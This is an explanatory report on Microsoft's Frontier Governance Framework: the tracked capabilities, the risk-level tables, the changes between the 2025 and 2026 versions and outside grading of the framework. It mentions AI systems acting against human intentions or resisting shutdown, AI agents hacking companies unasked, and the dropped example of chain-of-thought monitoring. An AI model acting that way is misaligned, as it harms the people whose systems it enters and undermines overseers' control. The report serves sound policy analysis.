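# Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and the capabilities it tracks

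## What the framework is and where it came from

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a policy document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its most advanced AI models, how it tests for them, and what it does when it finds one. The current text dates from February 2026 and replaced the first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which appeared a year earlier. It covers only harms on the scale of national security or public safety, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Bias, everyday fraud and most other problems fall to Microsoft's Responsible AI programme, the general rules and reviews for all its AI models and products. From July 2025 through June 2026, that programme handled more than 450 reviews of what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and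 features, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

Many AI developers now publish similar documents, usually called "frontier AI safety frameworks", where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, in *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the usual contents into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. A framework states how a company intends to act, and it can be hard to hold the company to it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' documents and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored only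 54 percent.

OpenAI published a different document with the same title on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's approach to dangerous capabilities is based mainly on an older text, the Preparedness Framework.

### The commitments of May 2024

Microsoft's framework grew out of a voluntary pledge called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to it. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Microsoft with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's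 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA's archive copy of the government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives the full text of the eight commitments. The first five concern risk. Companies undertook to assess their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they mitigated it, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They would also describe how they planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.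 The last three commitments concern accountability and openness. Companies would assign roles and resources, report publicly on their progress (with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details), and explain what part outsiders play in the process.

The pledge leaves a lot to the companies. It doesn't require a framework to cover biological weapons, cyberattack or any other specific danger, although *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists identifying risks as a framework's first component. Companies may also base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, as long as someone could check whether a model has crossed them. The pledge has no penalties. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on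 AI safety, welcomed it the day it was announced but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Microsoft's framework meets some parts of the pledge well and others poorly. It sets a recognisable threshold for intolerable risk, since Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical and says it will release one only at low or medium, after mitigation if necessary. It also covers the extreme case, in which Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk and will pause development and deployment until it can. The thresholds are poorly explained. Microsoft says it defines them in words instead of numbers to stay flexible while the science is young, and mentions that internal and external experts advised on its list of capabilities, but it does not explain why the boundary between medium and high falls where it does.

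### From screening to release

The procedure starts with a screening called the leading indicator assessment. Microsoft runs the model through benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematical reasoning and software engineering, on the assumption that generally strong models are the most likely to have dangerous skills. If the model performs at the frontier, Microsoft does a deeper capability assessment, testing for each dangerous capability and giving the model one of the four ratings for it. If the rating is low or medium, Microsoft may release the model with the ordinary safeguards of its Responsible AI programme. A high or critical rating leads to further review, tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and safety measures such as training it to refuse harmful requests, after which Microsoft rates it again. The results then go, with a recommendation,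 to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates, who make the final decision on release.

The 2026 version of the framework lists five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

### The vocabulary

Each item on that list is a *tracked capability*, or, in the 2026 wording, a "tracked high-risk capability". It is narrower than a *risk domain*, a broad area of possible harm that a developer chooses to assess. For example, cyberattack is a risk domain that includes everything from a phishing email to the shutdown of a power grid. Within that domain, Microsoft tracks a model's ability to significantly help someone planning highly disruptive or destructive attacks. A model that only helps an unskilled person with low-level phishing is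 rated medium, and Microsoft may release it.

The usual word for such help is *uplift*, meaning the extra ability a model gives a person to do something harmful, beyond what existing tools and information already give. If a chemistry student asks a model for a procedure that is in any university library, the answer may save an afternoon, but the uplift is close to zero. Uplift therefore depends on what counts as already existing. Microsoft counts whatever is available at the time of the assessment, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. As free models improve, a new model with the same skills gives less uplift than it would have given a year before, and could in principle earn a lower rating even though the world has become no safer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a fixed baseline for the second of its three CBRN tiers, comparing the help a novice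 gets from a model with the tools available in 2021. This baseline doesn't drift, but a great many models will eventually exceed it, including some whose restriction would prevent very little because people can download equivalent help for free.

A *capability threshold* is a description of what a model can do that places it at low, medium, high or critical risk. For advanced autonomy, a model is at medium risk if it can do software tasks worth a few hours of human labour but needs a person to step in when something complicated goes wrong. It is at high risk if it can do several days' worth of general work and correct for complicated errors itself. No test score marks the boundary between levels, so assessors have to judge which description fits.

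Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss another kind of threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much. For example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this approach more principled. It requires estimating the probability, which is hard for an attack that has never happened. Developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead. METR, a research non-profit, counted nine developers that have them, including Microsoft, in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

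A third kind of threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in *FLOP*, or single arithmetic operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that computation can serve as an indirect measure of risk because models have so far become more capable as developers used more computation to train them. In the 2025 version of its framework, Microsoft promised to screen any model whose pre-training, the first broad phase of learning from data, took more than 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros). It called the link between computation and performance imperfect and said it would revisit the figure.

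The last distinction is between *first-party models*, which Microsoft developed, and *third-party models*, which another company developed and Microsoft hosts, adapts or builds into products. Microsoft trains its own models and also sells customers access to others, including OpenAI's, according to the Thai-language report in MGR Online, *Microsoft ตั้งกลุ่มธุรกิจใหม่ 'Microsoft Frontier' เน้นนำ AI ช่วยองค์กร*. In the entries on the two newest capabilities, Microsoft says the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". The framework expressly includes third-party models when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes them, which means giving them a large amount of further training.

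### The two versions

The 2025 version is dated the month of the French summit, in keeping with the pledge. By the 2026 revision, the main pressure had shifted from voluntary promises to law. Microsoft's change log describes the revision as a one-year update that followed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and new laws in California and New York. The log lists changes in six short entries, and comparing the two versions shows what most of those changes involved.

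| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those it expects to have frontier capabilities or is optimising for them; any above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training | Those within the scope of frontier-model laws; those it fine-tunes with more than a third of the base model's computation |
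| Repeat of the deeper capability assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in a deployed model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days of adoption, for all material revisions |

In two of the log's entries, Microsoft describes "adjusting" a cadence, one to match regulatory obligations and the other to match emerging industry standards, but doesn't state that both changes loosened the schedule. Microsoft halved the minimum frequency of its own reviews of the framework. It also dropped the fixed timetable for repeating the closer tests, which now happens only if someone notices that a model's risk has materially changed. Microsoft still screens models with general benchmarks every six months, which should catch some of those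 changes. The revision is stricter about publication, because it replaces "where appropriate" with a 30-day limit that outsiders can check.

The 2025 version of the framework gave automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer) as an example of how Microsoft might monitor a model in use. The 2026 version omits this example, and the change log has no specific entry for the deletion. Only the log's final entry, "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency", could cover it. The deletion does not show that Microsoft stopped the monitoring.

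Microsoft does not appear to have issued a later version as of early October 2026. If the company has kept to its 30-day rule, any material revision it adopted before September would be public by now. The next review is due by February 2027, but Microsoft promises only an "explicit discussion" of possible improvements, which may not lead to a new text. The six-monthly schedule also called for a discussion around August 2025, and the change log lists no revision from that time.

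Microsoft's transparency report, published later in 2026, says the company updated the framework "to address loss of control risks". This fits the February revision, so it need not refer to a newer one. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a consultation on 14 September on a separate document, a draft code of conduct for the company's own models. The code covers how a model should behave, while the framework covers what Microsoft tests for and when it holds a model back. Under the draft, Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said the company would use the final text to train its models, as The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reported.

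## How Microsoft decides which capabilities to track

Microsoft's test for which capabilities to track amounts to three conditions, spread across the framework's introduction and the lines above its list of tracked capabilities. Microsoft kept this wording unchanged from 2025 to 2026. First, Microsoft must believe that the capability "could emerge over the short-to-medium term". Second, the capability must be able to threaten national security, or public safety on a large scale, if nobody mitigates it. Third, the danger must come mainly from what the model can do, more than from the product around it, the people using it or the local law.

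Microsoft leaves "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to research, its own and other people's, but doesn't say how many years away a capability must be to count as longer-term. "Speculative" is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the danger is improbable or that nobody has worked out how it would come about. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of how its members choose risks and set thresholds, says that a risk needs a credible pathway to extreme harm but can still be unlikely. On that reading, an improbable catastrophe belongs on the list if someone can trace the steps that lead to it. Microsoft's wording is compatible with that reading and with a stricter one.

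The severity condition is just as loose, since "at-scale" could mean a hundred deaths or a hundred thousand. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers share no standard figure, but it mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Microsoft does specify that it judges severity "if not appropriately mitigated", which means as though the safeguards were absent, so it can't leave biological weapons off the list on the grounds that its filters already block questions about them.

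The capability condition separates the framework from the Responsible AI programme. A model that can guide someone through making a nerve agent is dangerous in any country and any product. Whether a hiring tool discriminates, by contrast, depends on how the employer uses it and how local law defines discrimination. Microsoft calls risks of this second kind "culturally contextual" and handles them through the Responsible AI programme.

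### What the 2026 version changed

The conditions stayed the same, but Microsoft rewrote its account of how it applies them. In the 2025 version, Microsoft said it was studying a range of possible risks, continually assessing their severity and likelihood, and adding the "highest-priority risks" to the framework. It also promised to revisit the list "frequently" as technology and understanding changed.

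The 2026 version has a new subsection that lists six ways Microsoft identifies capabilities: research, literature reviews, conversations with outside experts, incident monitoring, horizon scanning (looking for early signs of future developments) and open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without deciding beforehand which harm they are looking for. Literature reviews find dangers that somebody has already written about, and incident monitoring finds those that have already caused trouble. Open-ended red teaming is the most likely of the six to find something peculiar to a new model. Microsoft doesn't say how often it does any of this or how many people are involved.

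When one of these sources reveals a new risk, Microsoft assesses its severity and likelihood. It then uses the framework to manage risks that affect national security or public safety at scale. The old phrase "highest-priority" implied a ranking, so Microsoft could leave out a risk it considered serious because others were worse. Taken literally, the new wording commits Microsoft to more, because it covers every risk that meets the threshold.

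Microsoft has dropped its promise to revisit the list frequently. It has also removed the word "ongoing" from its description of the severity and likelihood assessment, which it now ties to the discovery of new risks. These changes matter most for risks that Microsoft already knows about and has decided not to track, because the new subsection doesn't require anyone to reassess them. Microsoft might do so in its yearly discussion of the whole framework, and it still says in general terms that it will keep the document current with new developments, but neither is a commitment to reconsider a risk it has decided not to track.

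Microsoft says its general programme handles risks that don't threaten national security or public safety at scale. But the new subsection doesn't name a programme for risks that are severe enough but too distant or speculative. These fall under the "ongoing research" mentioned in the introduction, and Microsoft doesn't say who decides when a risk is no longer speculative.

### Risk modelling

The other addition is risk modelling, which means working out in detail how a harm might happen. Microsoft now says it does this for every tracked capability, with advice from outside experts. Each risk model is supposed to cover specific scenarios and attackers, how an AI model could raise or lower the risk, the technical bottlenecks, and how severe and likely the outcome would be.

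Suppose a graduate student wants to release a toxin in a train station. The student must choose the toxin, get the ingredients, make it, keep it stable and disperse it. If people who try this usually fail at dispersal, dispersal is the bottleneck, and a model that explains everything except dispersal adds little to the danger. Microsoft says it uses bottlenecks in its first screening to rule out some scenarios. The scenarios it prioritizes then guide closer testing.

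It is unclear how the screening benchmarks relate to the bottlenecks. The benchmarks cover the same six general abilities that Microsoft listed in 2025, before it mentioned risk modelling. Microsoft's staff may have matched each bottleneck to one of the six, but the company has not published such a match.

Risk modelling also doesn't explain how Microsoft chose the capabilities on its list, because Microsoft promises it for capabilities it already tracks. Microsoft decides whether to track a capability using the severity and likelihood assessment, but says much less about that assessment than about risk modelling.

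### Five candidates

Running some familiar dangers through the three conditions shows how far the published wording goes.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were an almost easy choice to track. The potential harm is obviously severe, and the knowledge is dangerous whatever product delivers it. Timing required a judgement, because Microsoft had to believe in February 2025 that models could fairly soon give a would-be attacker significant help, and it published no forecast. Microsoft also made a judgement by grouping the four kinds of weapon together. Good advice may help a chemist a great deal, but a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. If Microsoft had assessed the four separately, nuclear weapons might have counted as a longer-term concern. The developer Cohere did separate them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety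 Frameworks* reports that Cohere rejects radiological and nuclear risks in its framework on the grounds that the studies behind them are immature and often don't clearly explain how the harm would happen.

Cyberattack meets the severity condition by definition, because Microsoft tracks only help with "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks. It fits the capability condition less neatly because the harm depends on the user. The skill that finds a flaw in a hospital's software is useful both for repairing it and for breaking in. The Frontier Model Forum lists this overlap among the field's special difficulties. Microsoft evidently accepts the overlap, and its list would be very short otherwise. Microsoft hasn't published its judgement on fraud. If a model helped criminals run millions of small scams, the losses could reach the tens of billions of dollars that the Forum calls catastrophic,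 without any single attack disrupting anything. Microsoft doesn't say whether financial losses alone can be a matter of public safety.

Microsoft's conditions for tracking a capability don't adequately explain why it tracks advanced autonomy, which it defines as the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help, including AI research. A model that does an accountant's job from start to finish fits the first part of that definition but threatens nobody's safety, so a further argument is needed to link autonomy to catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum offers two: systems that automate AI research could improve faster than anyone can govern them, and systems could pursue unintended goals that arose in training. Microsoft gives neither argument in either version of its framework when it explains what it tracks and why. The Forum also calls these risks "entirely novel", without historical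 precedents or established ways to assess them, which seems close to "speculative". Cohere rejected autonomy and self-replication for the same reasons it gave for nuclear risks, while Microsoft came to the opposite conclusion without making its reasons clear.

Harmful manipulation failed the test in 2025 and passed it in 2026, although its wording had not changed. The harm could plausibly be severe, for instance if a foreign government used a model to mislead voters across a whole country, and Microsoft's definition includes the words "at scale". Again, it is less clear that the risk meets the capability condition. Microsoft writes in its entry on manipulation that persuasion risks "often stem from specific model deployments and interaction contexts", which is its usual reason for leaving a risk to the general programme. Either Microsoft now thinks that the model's own persuasive skill contributes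 enough to the danger, or the capability condition was never strict, or something outside the test decided the outcome. The legal pressure behind the revision makes the last explanation hard to dismiss.

Microsoft does not include biased output on the list. The framework's introduction gives bias and discrimination as examples of risks that depend on the setting and on laws that vary from place to place. However, if hospitals across a country used one biased model to decide which patients to treat first, many people could die. The 2026 subsection gives only one reason for leaving a risk out, which is that it does not threaten national security or public safety at scale. By that test alone, the hospital case might belong on the list, while the introduction's remark about context suggests leaving it off. Microsoft has not said which passage takes precedence when the two conflict.

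### What Microsoft has not published

Most of these uncertainties would shrink if Microsoft published the results of its severity and likelihood assessments, but it hasn't released even rough ratings such as "likely" or "severe". It also hasn't named the experts who advised on the list. Microsoft hasn't published the candidates it rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered mass surveillance, for example, and rejected it or never considered it. It also doesn't say what would lead it to remove a capability from the list.

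Some of this may need to stay private, because a detailed account of the most feasible way to misuse a model would help people who want to do so, and Microsoft says it takes care with such information. But a list of rejected candidates with a sentence on each would reveal little, and other companies have published some details of their own process. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, named outside collaborators who helped it settle on its risk domains. Elon Musk's company xAI named four bodies that worked on its model of biological and chemical threats. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, although they did not explain why the risks they left out don't meet those criteria.

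The criteria that the assessment reports include whether a risk is measurable. Microsoft's test doesn't require this, so the company could list loss of control and harmful manipulation while still researching how to evaluate them. This approach can help a company notice a danger for which no test exists sooner than if it tracked only what it could measure, but listing a capability doesn't guarantee that anyone can check a model for it.

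Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any update to the company's practices under the framework before Microsoft adopts it. This presumably includes changes to the list of tracked capabilities, but Microsoft doesn't say who proposes them or whether the officer can reject them.

### How outside graders scored the 2025 version

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, examined the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They marked each framework against each criterion on a seven-step scale, on which zero means no mention, 10 percent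 a bare acknowledgement, and 50 percent decent information with important gaps. One researcher scored the first three headings, a second scored governance, and two others reviewed all the marks.

Microsoft scored 18 percent overall, the median, and tied with Amazon for sixth place among the twelve companies. It scored 28 percent on risk treatment, 25 percent on governance and 13 percent on risk analysis. Its 7 percent on risk identification tied with Cohere and the South Korean company Naver for the lowest mark. In their summary, the graders complained of "no indication of risk modelling" and of no justification for focusing on certain risk domains.

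The marks behind the 7 percent show where the 2026 version helps.

| What the graders looked for | Mark for the 2025 version | What the 2026 version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the main risks in the literature | 25% | Loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Reasons for leaving risks out | 0% | One general reason, with no candidates named |
| A process for finding unknown risks | 0% | Open-ended red teaming, horizon scanning and incident monitoring, without details of staff or time |
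| Published risk models | 0% | A promise to model each tracked capability, but no published models |
| A precise method for risk modelling | 0% | A list of what the models should cover, but no method |
| Use of red-team findings to revise risk models | 0% | Nothing explicit |
| Priority for severe and probable risks | 50% | Priority for scenarios within each capability, but still no published scores |
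| Outside validation of risk models | 10% | Experts who "inform" the models, with no promise that they review the result |

The process for finding unknown risks is probably the most substantial improvement. Microsoft now names open-ended red teaming as a way to find new risks. No company scored above 10 percent on this criterion, and Amazon got its 10 percent for saying less than Microsoft now does, only that its red teamers bring early insights into emerging capabilities. To score well, Microsoft would also have to describe the testers' expertise, time and access to the model, and explain why these are enough.

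Microsoft says its risk models guide its red teams. If a red team finds a route to harm that a risk model missed, it would make sense to revise the model, but Microsoft doesn't promise to.

The grading covers only documents, so Microsoft may have been modelling risks in 2025 without mentioning it. The criteria come from a proposal that Siméon Campos, one of the six graders, wrote with others, so the team was partly measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The standard is deliberately high, and the best mark for risk identification was OpenAI's 32 percent.

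Under these weights, a company can also raise its score by listing more capabilities. Google DeepMind got 75 percent for coverage and was the only company to include all four domains that the graders suggested. If Microsoft's two additions earned it the same mark, its score for risk identification would rise from 7 to 17 percent, just above the median of 16, even if it explained none of its choices. The graders might refuse full credit, though, because the two capabilities have no risk levels yet.

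### Whether Microsoft followed the industry

A simpler explanation for the list is that Microsoft looked at what other developers tracked and did the same, and the dates fit. In August 2024, METR compared the three detailed policies that existed before the Seoul summit, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that they covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous replication or automated AI research. Six months later, Microsoft published a list of weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, with AI research as its example of autonomy. METR counted twelve published policies by March 2025 and still twelve in December 2025, when it again used the same dangers to illustrate what capability thresholds cover.

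The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report says consensus is emerging around three domains, the same three that Microsoft originally listed, in the same order. But the report isn't independent support for Microsoft's list, because it came out four months later and surveys the frameworks of the Forum's six members, including Microsoft. The Forum also claims only that every member covers at least two of the three domains, so Microsoft could have left one out and still fit that description. The SaferAI graders found that Anthropic had not made cyber operations a priority and that Meta did not mention loss of control.

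Autonomy is the capability that best indicates whether Microsoft derived its list from its own conditions or borrowed it. Microsoft doesn't explain how autonomy leads to a threat to national security, as one might expect if it had derived the item from those conditions. This is only weak evidence of borrowing, because Microsoft doesn't argue for the other capabilities either, including biological weapons, where the argument is easy. Companies can also produce similar lists without copying each other. The Frontier Model Forum describes the study of these threats as work shared among developers, independent researchers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and companies that consult the same people will tend to worry about the same things.

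By the time of the 2026 version, the Forum had published selection criteria that Microsoft could have adopted. The Forum says frameworks are most useful for risks where the model adds to the danger already posed by existing tools such as search engines, the harm is severe and widespread, there is a credible pathway to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible once triggered. Microsoft cites the Forum's report in the 2026 version as an example of work it contributes to and learns from, but it left its own conditions unchanged. Those conditions cover severity and, roughly, credibility. The comparison with existing tools appears only later, through the word "uplift" in the definitions of weapons and cyberattack and in the rating of individual models. The conditions don't include speed or irreversibility.

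Of the two additions, loss of control fits the Forum's autonomy domain, which is broader than Microsoft's and includes systems that act against human intentions. Harmful manipulation fits none of the Forum's three domains, and a slow distortion of people's beliefs is a poor match for harm that happens before anyone can respond. Industry habit can therefore explain most of the 2025 list, but it only weakly explains the inclusion of manipulation, which the EU's code of practice explains better.

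## The three original capabilities and their risk levels

Microsoft has published risk levels for the three capabilities on its 2025 list, but not yet for loss of control or harmful manipulation. The levels appear in an appendix with one table per capability, and Microsoft kept all three tables in the 2026 version with the same thresholds. The most important boundary is between medium and high risk, above which ordinary safeguards are no longer enough.

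### CBRN weapons

Microsoft defines this capability as a model's ability to give significant uplift to someone who wants to develop and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

| Level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't answer questions about developing and delivering such weapons, or answers only with public information |
| Medium | Gives an expert (PhD-level education in a related field) some help in developing a known threat |
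| High | Gives an expert meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a novel threat, or gives a medium-skilled person (such as someone with a science degree) meaningful uplift with a known one |
| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful uplift in developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one |

The levels depend on how skilled the person is and whether the threat is known or novel. Microsoft doesn't explain this choice, but the reasoning is easy to infer. People with little training far outnumber experts, so a model that enables novices to make a known weapon adds many potential attackers. Experts can already do much of the work on known weapons themselves, so a model adds more danger if it helps them make something new, for which there may be no vaccine or detector.

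Arranging the descriptions by skill and threat shows which combinations Microsoft has left out.

| Who gets the help | Known threat | Novel threat | Highly dangerous novel threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Medium for "some assistance"; no level for meaningful uplift | High | Critical |
| Medium-skilled person | High | No level | No level |
| Low-skilled person | Critical | No level | No level |

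Most of the gaps are harmless because any sensible assessor would fill them in the same way. For example, if a model that helps a science graduate with a known weapon is high risk, one that helps the same graduate with a novel weapon should be at least high risk.

The gap in the expert's row is more serious. Suppose a microbiologist with a doctorate is trying to produce a pathogen that others have already weaponized, and has been stuck on one step for months until a model finds the mistake. This is more than "some assistance", so the medium description is too weak, but the high description doesn't apply because the threat isn't novel. One assessor could choose medium because it is the only level that mentions experts and known threats together. Another could choose high because Microsoft uses "meaningful uplift" only at that level and above. The case is plausible because it requires neither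 a scientific breakthrough nor an amateur learning to do an expert's job.

The levels are also inconsistent about delivery, meaning how the attacker gets the weapon to its victims. The medium level covers only developing a weapon, and the high level covers developing and delivering one, but the critical level leaves out delivery for experts. Taken literally, a model that helps an expert invent a toxin but can't help disperse it doesn't meet the high description, yet it meets the critical one if the toxin is "highly dangerous", a term Microsoft doesn't define.

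A model can also be rated low because it refuses to answer, even though it may still have the knowledge. This wording makes sense for a model that has been through safety training, because Microsoft uses the same levels to rate models before and after it adds safeguards. But before Microsoft adds them, an assessor who took refusals at face value could rate a dangerous model as low. Microsoft tries to prevent this by having testers draw out a model's full abilities, for example with further training.

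All four kinds of weapon share one scale, so the same few sentences must apply to both a nerve agent and a nuclear bomb. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) covers only biology and still describes setting and evaluating thresholds as challenging.

### Offensive cyberoperations

For cyberattack, Microsoft tracks a model's ability to significantly help someone carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure such as power grids.

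| Level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Helps gather public information about cyber threats, but can't meaningfully plan or execute an attack |
| Medium | Helps a low-skilled person with simple spoofing, phishing or social engineering by automating parts of the work, such as picking targets and planning, but not execution |
| High | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled person meaningful uplift in creating and conducting highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or writing complex malware |
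| Critical | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to develop and execute novel, effective strategies against hardened targets |

A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the maker has no fix for yet, and an exploit chain combines several exploits to get further into a system.

At medium, the model does parts of the preparation and a person carries out the attack, while at high the model helps with the attack itself. The damage also rises, from a phishing email to something like a regional power cut, and many real crimes fall in between. For example, a model might run a phishing campaign from start to finish, or help a moderately skilled criminal lock one small company's files and demand a ransom. Both go beyond the medium description, which excludes execution, but neither is clearly "highly disruptive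 or destructive", so an assessor would have to choose the closer description.

The high and critical levels overlap for attacks by low-skilled people. Suppose a beginner uses a model to find an unknown flaw in a water company's control system and shuts off the supply. This meets the high description because someone with little skill has carried out a highly disruptive attack using a new exploit. It also meets the critical description because a low-skilled person has found and exploited a major vulnerability. The critical description doesn't require disruption, so a beginner who used the same flaw only to display a harmless message on the operator's screen would still meet it, but would probably not meet the high one. Microsoft has to act in either case, since both levels call for further review and safeguards, but critical models are supposed to get stronger protection against theft.

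Other developers have had the same difficulties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls it "inherently difficult" to say when a model's cyber skills become an extreme risk. Programmers keep fixing old flaws and introducing new ones, so what counts as an advanced attack changes. The overlap between attack and defence adds to the difficulty. Developers describe the uplift they worry about as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that this leaves the decision to each company's judgement. There is also little agreement on what makes a target well protected, which is a problem for Microsoft's phrase "hardened targets".

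Testing doesn't settle these questions. In one common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercise specifies exactly what to look for, which a real attacker often doesn't know, and published solutions may have been in the model's training data. Cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, are more realistic but may have no defenders in them. The Forum therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but admits that nobody knows which combination is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

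The Forum also compares its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Microsoft's entry is the only one of the six that describes low and medium levels as well as the dangerous ones, so readers can see what Microsoft considers acceptable. It also includes expert attackers, whom developers generally leave out although such attackers may be able to do the most harm. But it mentions them only at the critical level and only in connection with hardened targets, so none of the four descriptions would clearly apply if a model helped a government's hackers break into a hundred poorly protected hospitals in a week.

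Some of Microsoft's wording closely resembles its competitors'. Anthropic's threshold mentions "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" and "developing complex malware", which are almost exactly Microsoft's examples for the high risk level. OpenAI's critical threshold includes novel strategies against hardened targets. These similarities don't show who wrote what first, but they are better evidence of borrowing than the overlap between the companies' lists of capabilities, because companies that reach the same conclusion independently rarely choose the same words.

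Most of the frameworks that the Forum surveyed have a threshold for models that can carry out all or most of an attack without a person, but Microsoft's does not. Its high and critical levels both depend on how much a model helps a human attacker, which is awkward when the model is the attacker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents. If an agent breaks into a company's systems without being asked to, an assessor has no human attacker's skill level to look up in the table. The assessor could still reason that a model able to do this alone could also do it for a beginner. Such cases might fit better under loss of control, once it has levels.

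Meta's thresholds, unlike Microsoft's, also include widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. This would cover the millions of small scams that are hard to place under Microsoft's definition of cyberattack.

### Advanced autonomy

Microsoft defines advanced autonomy as a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research and development.

| Level | What the model does |
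|---|---|
| Low | Completes a small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Completes more complex tasks by itself, including software tasks worth a few hours of human labour, but needs a person when complicated errors occur or its surroundings change |
| High | Completes a range of general tasks worth several days of human labour and corrects complicated errors, or completes the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of a human expert |
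| Critical | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly accelerating it |

The autonomy table differs from the other two because it describes no attacker or victim, and a model can move from low to high by getting better at ordinary office work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate thresholds for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Google DeepMind says it sets its thresholds by tracing the main routes to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need, whereas Microsoft's autonomy levels don't include a route to harm.

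Autonomy is still worth tracking. A model that can work for days without supervision could carry out many steps of an attack that would otherwise require a person, so autonomy can make the other two capabilities more dangerous. It is also a useful warning sign for harms developers haven't anticipated, because most large undertakings take a long time, and a model that loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to manage one alone.

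The argument is strongest for AI research, because faster progress there brings every dangerous capability sooner. If AI progress doubled in speed, twice as much would change between Microsoft's yearly discussions of the framework.

But without a specific harm to prevent, it's harder to know how to lower an autonomy rating. Microsoft can bring a weapons rating down to medium or low by training the model to refuse dangerous questions. It's less clear what a model should refuse when the skill is doing several days of accounting. Microsoft could limit the tools a product gives the model, or how long it may run, but the model would remain just as capable. Under a strict reading of the table, Microsoft would have to hold back any model that reliably does several days of general work, or make it worse at that work. Microsoft doesn't say which mitigations would lower an autonomy rating.

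### The autonomy levels in practice

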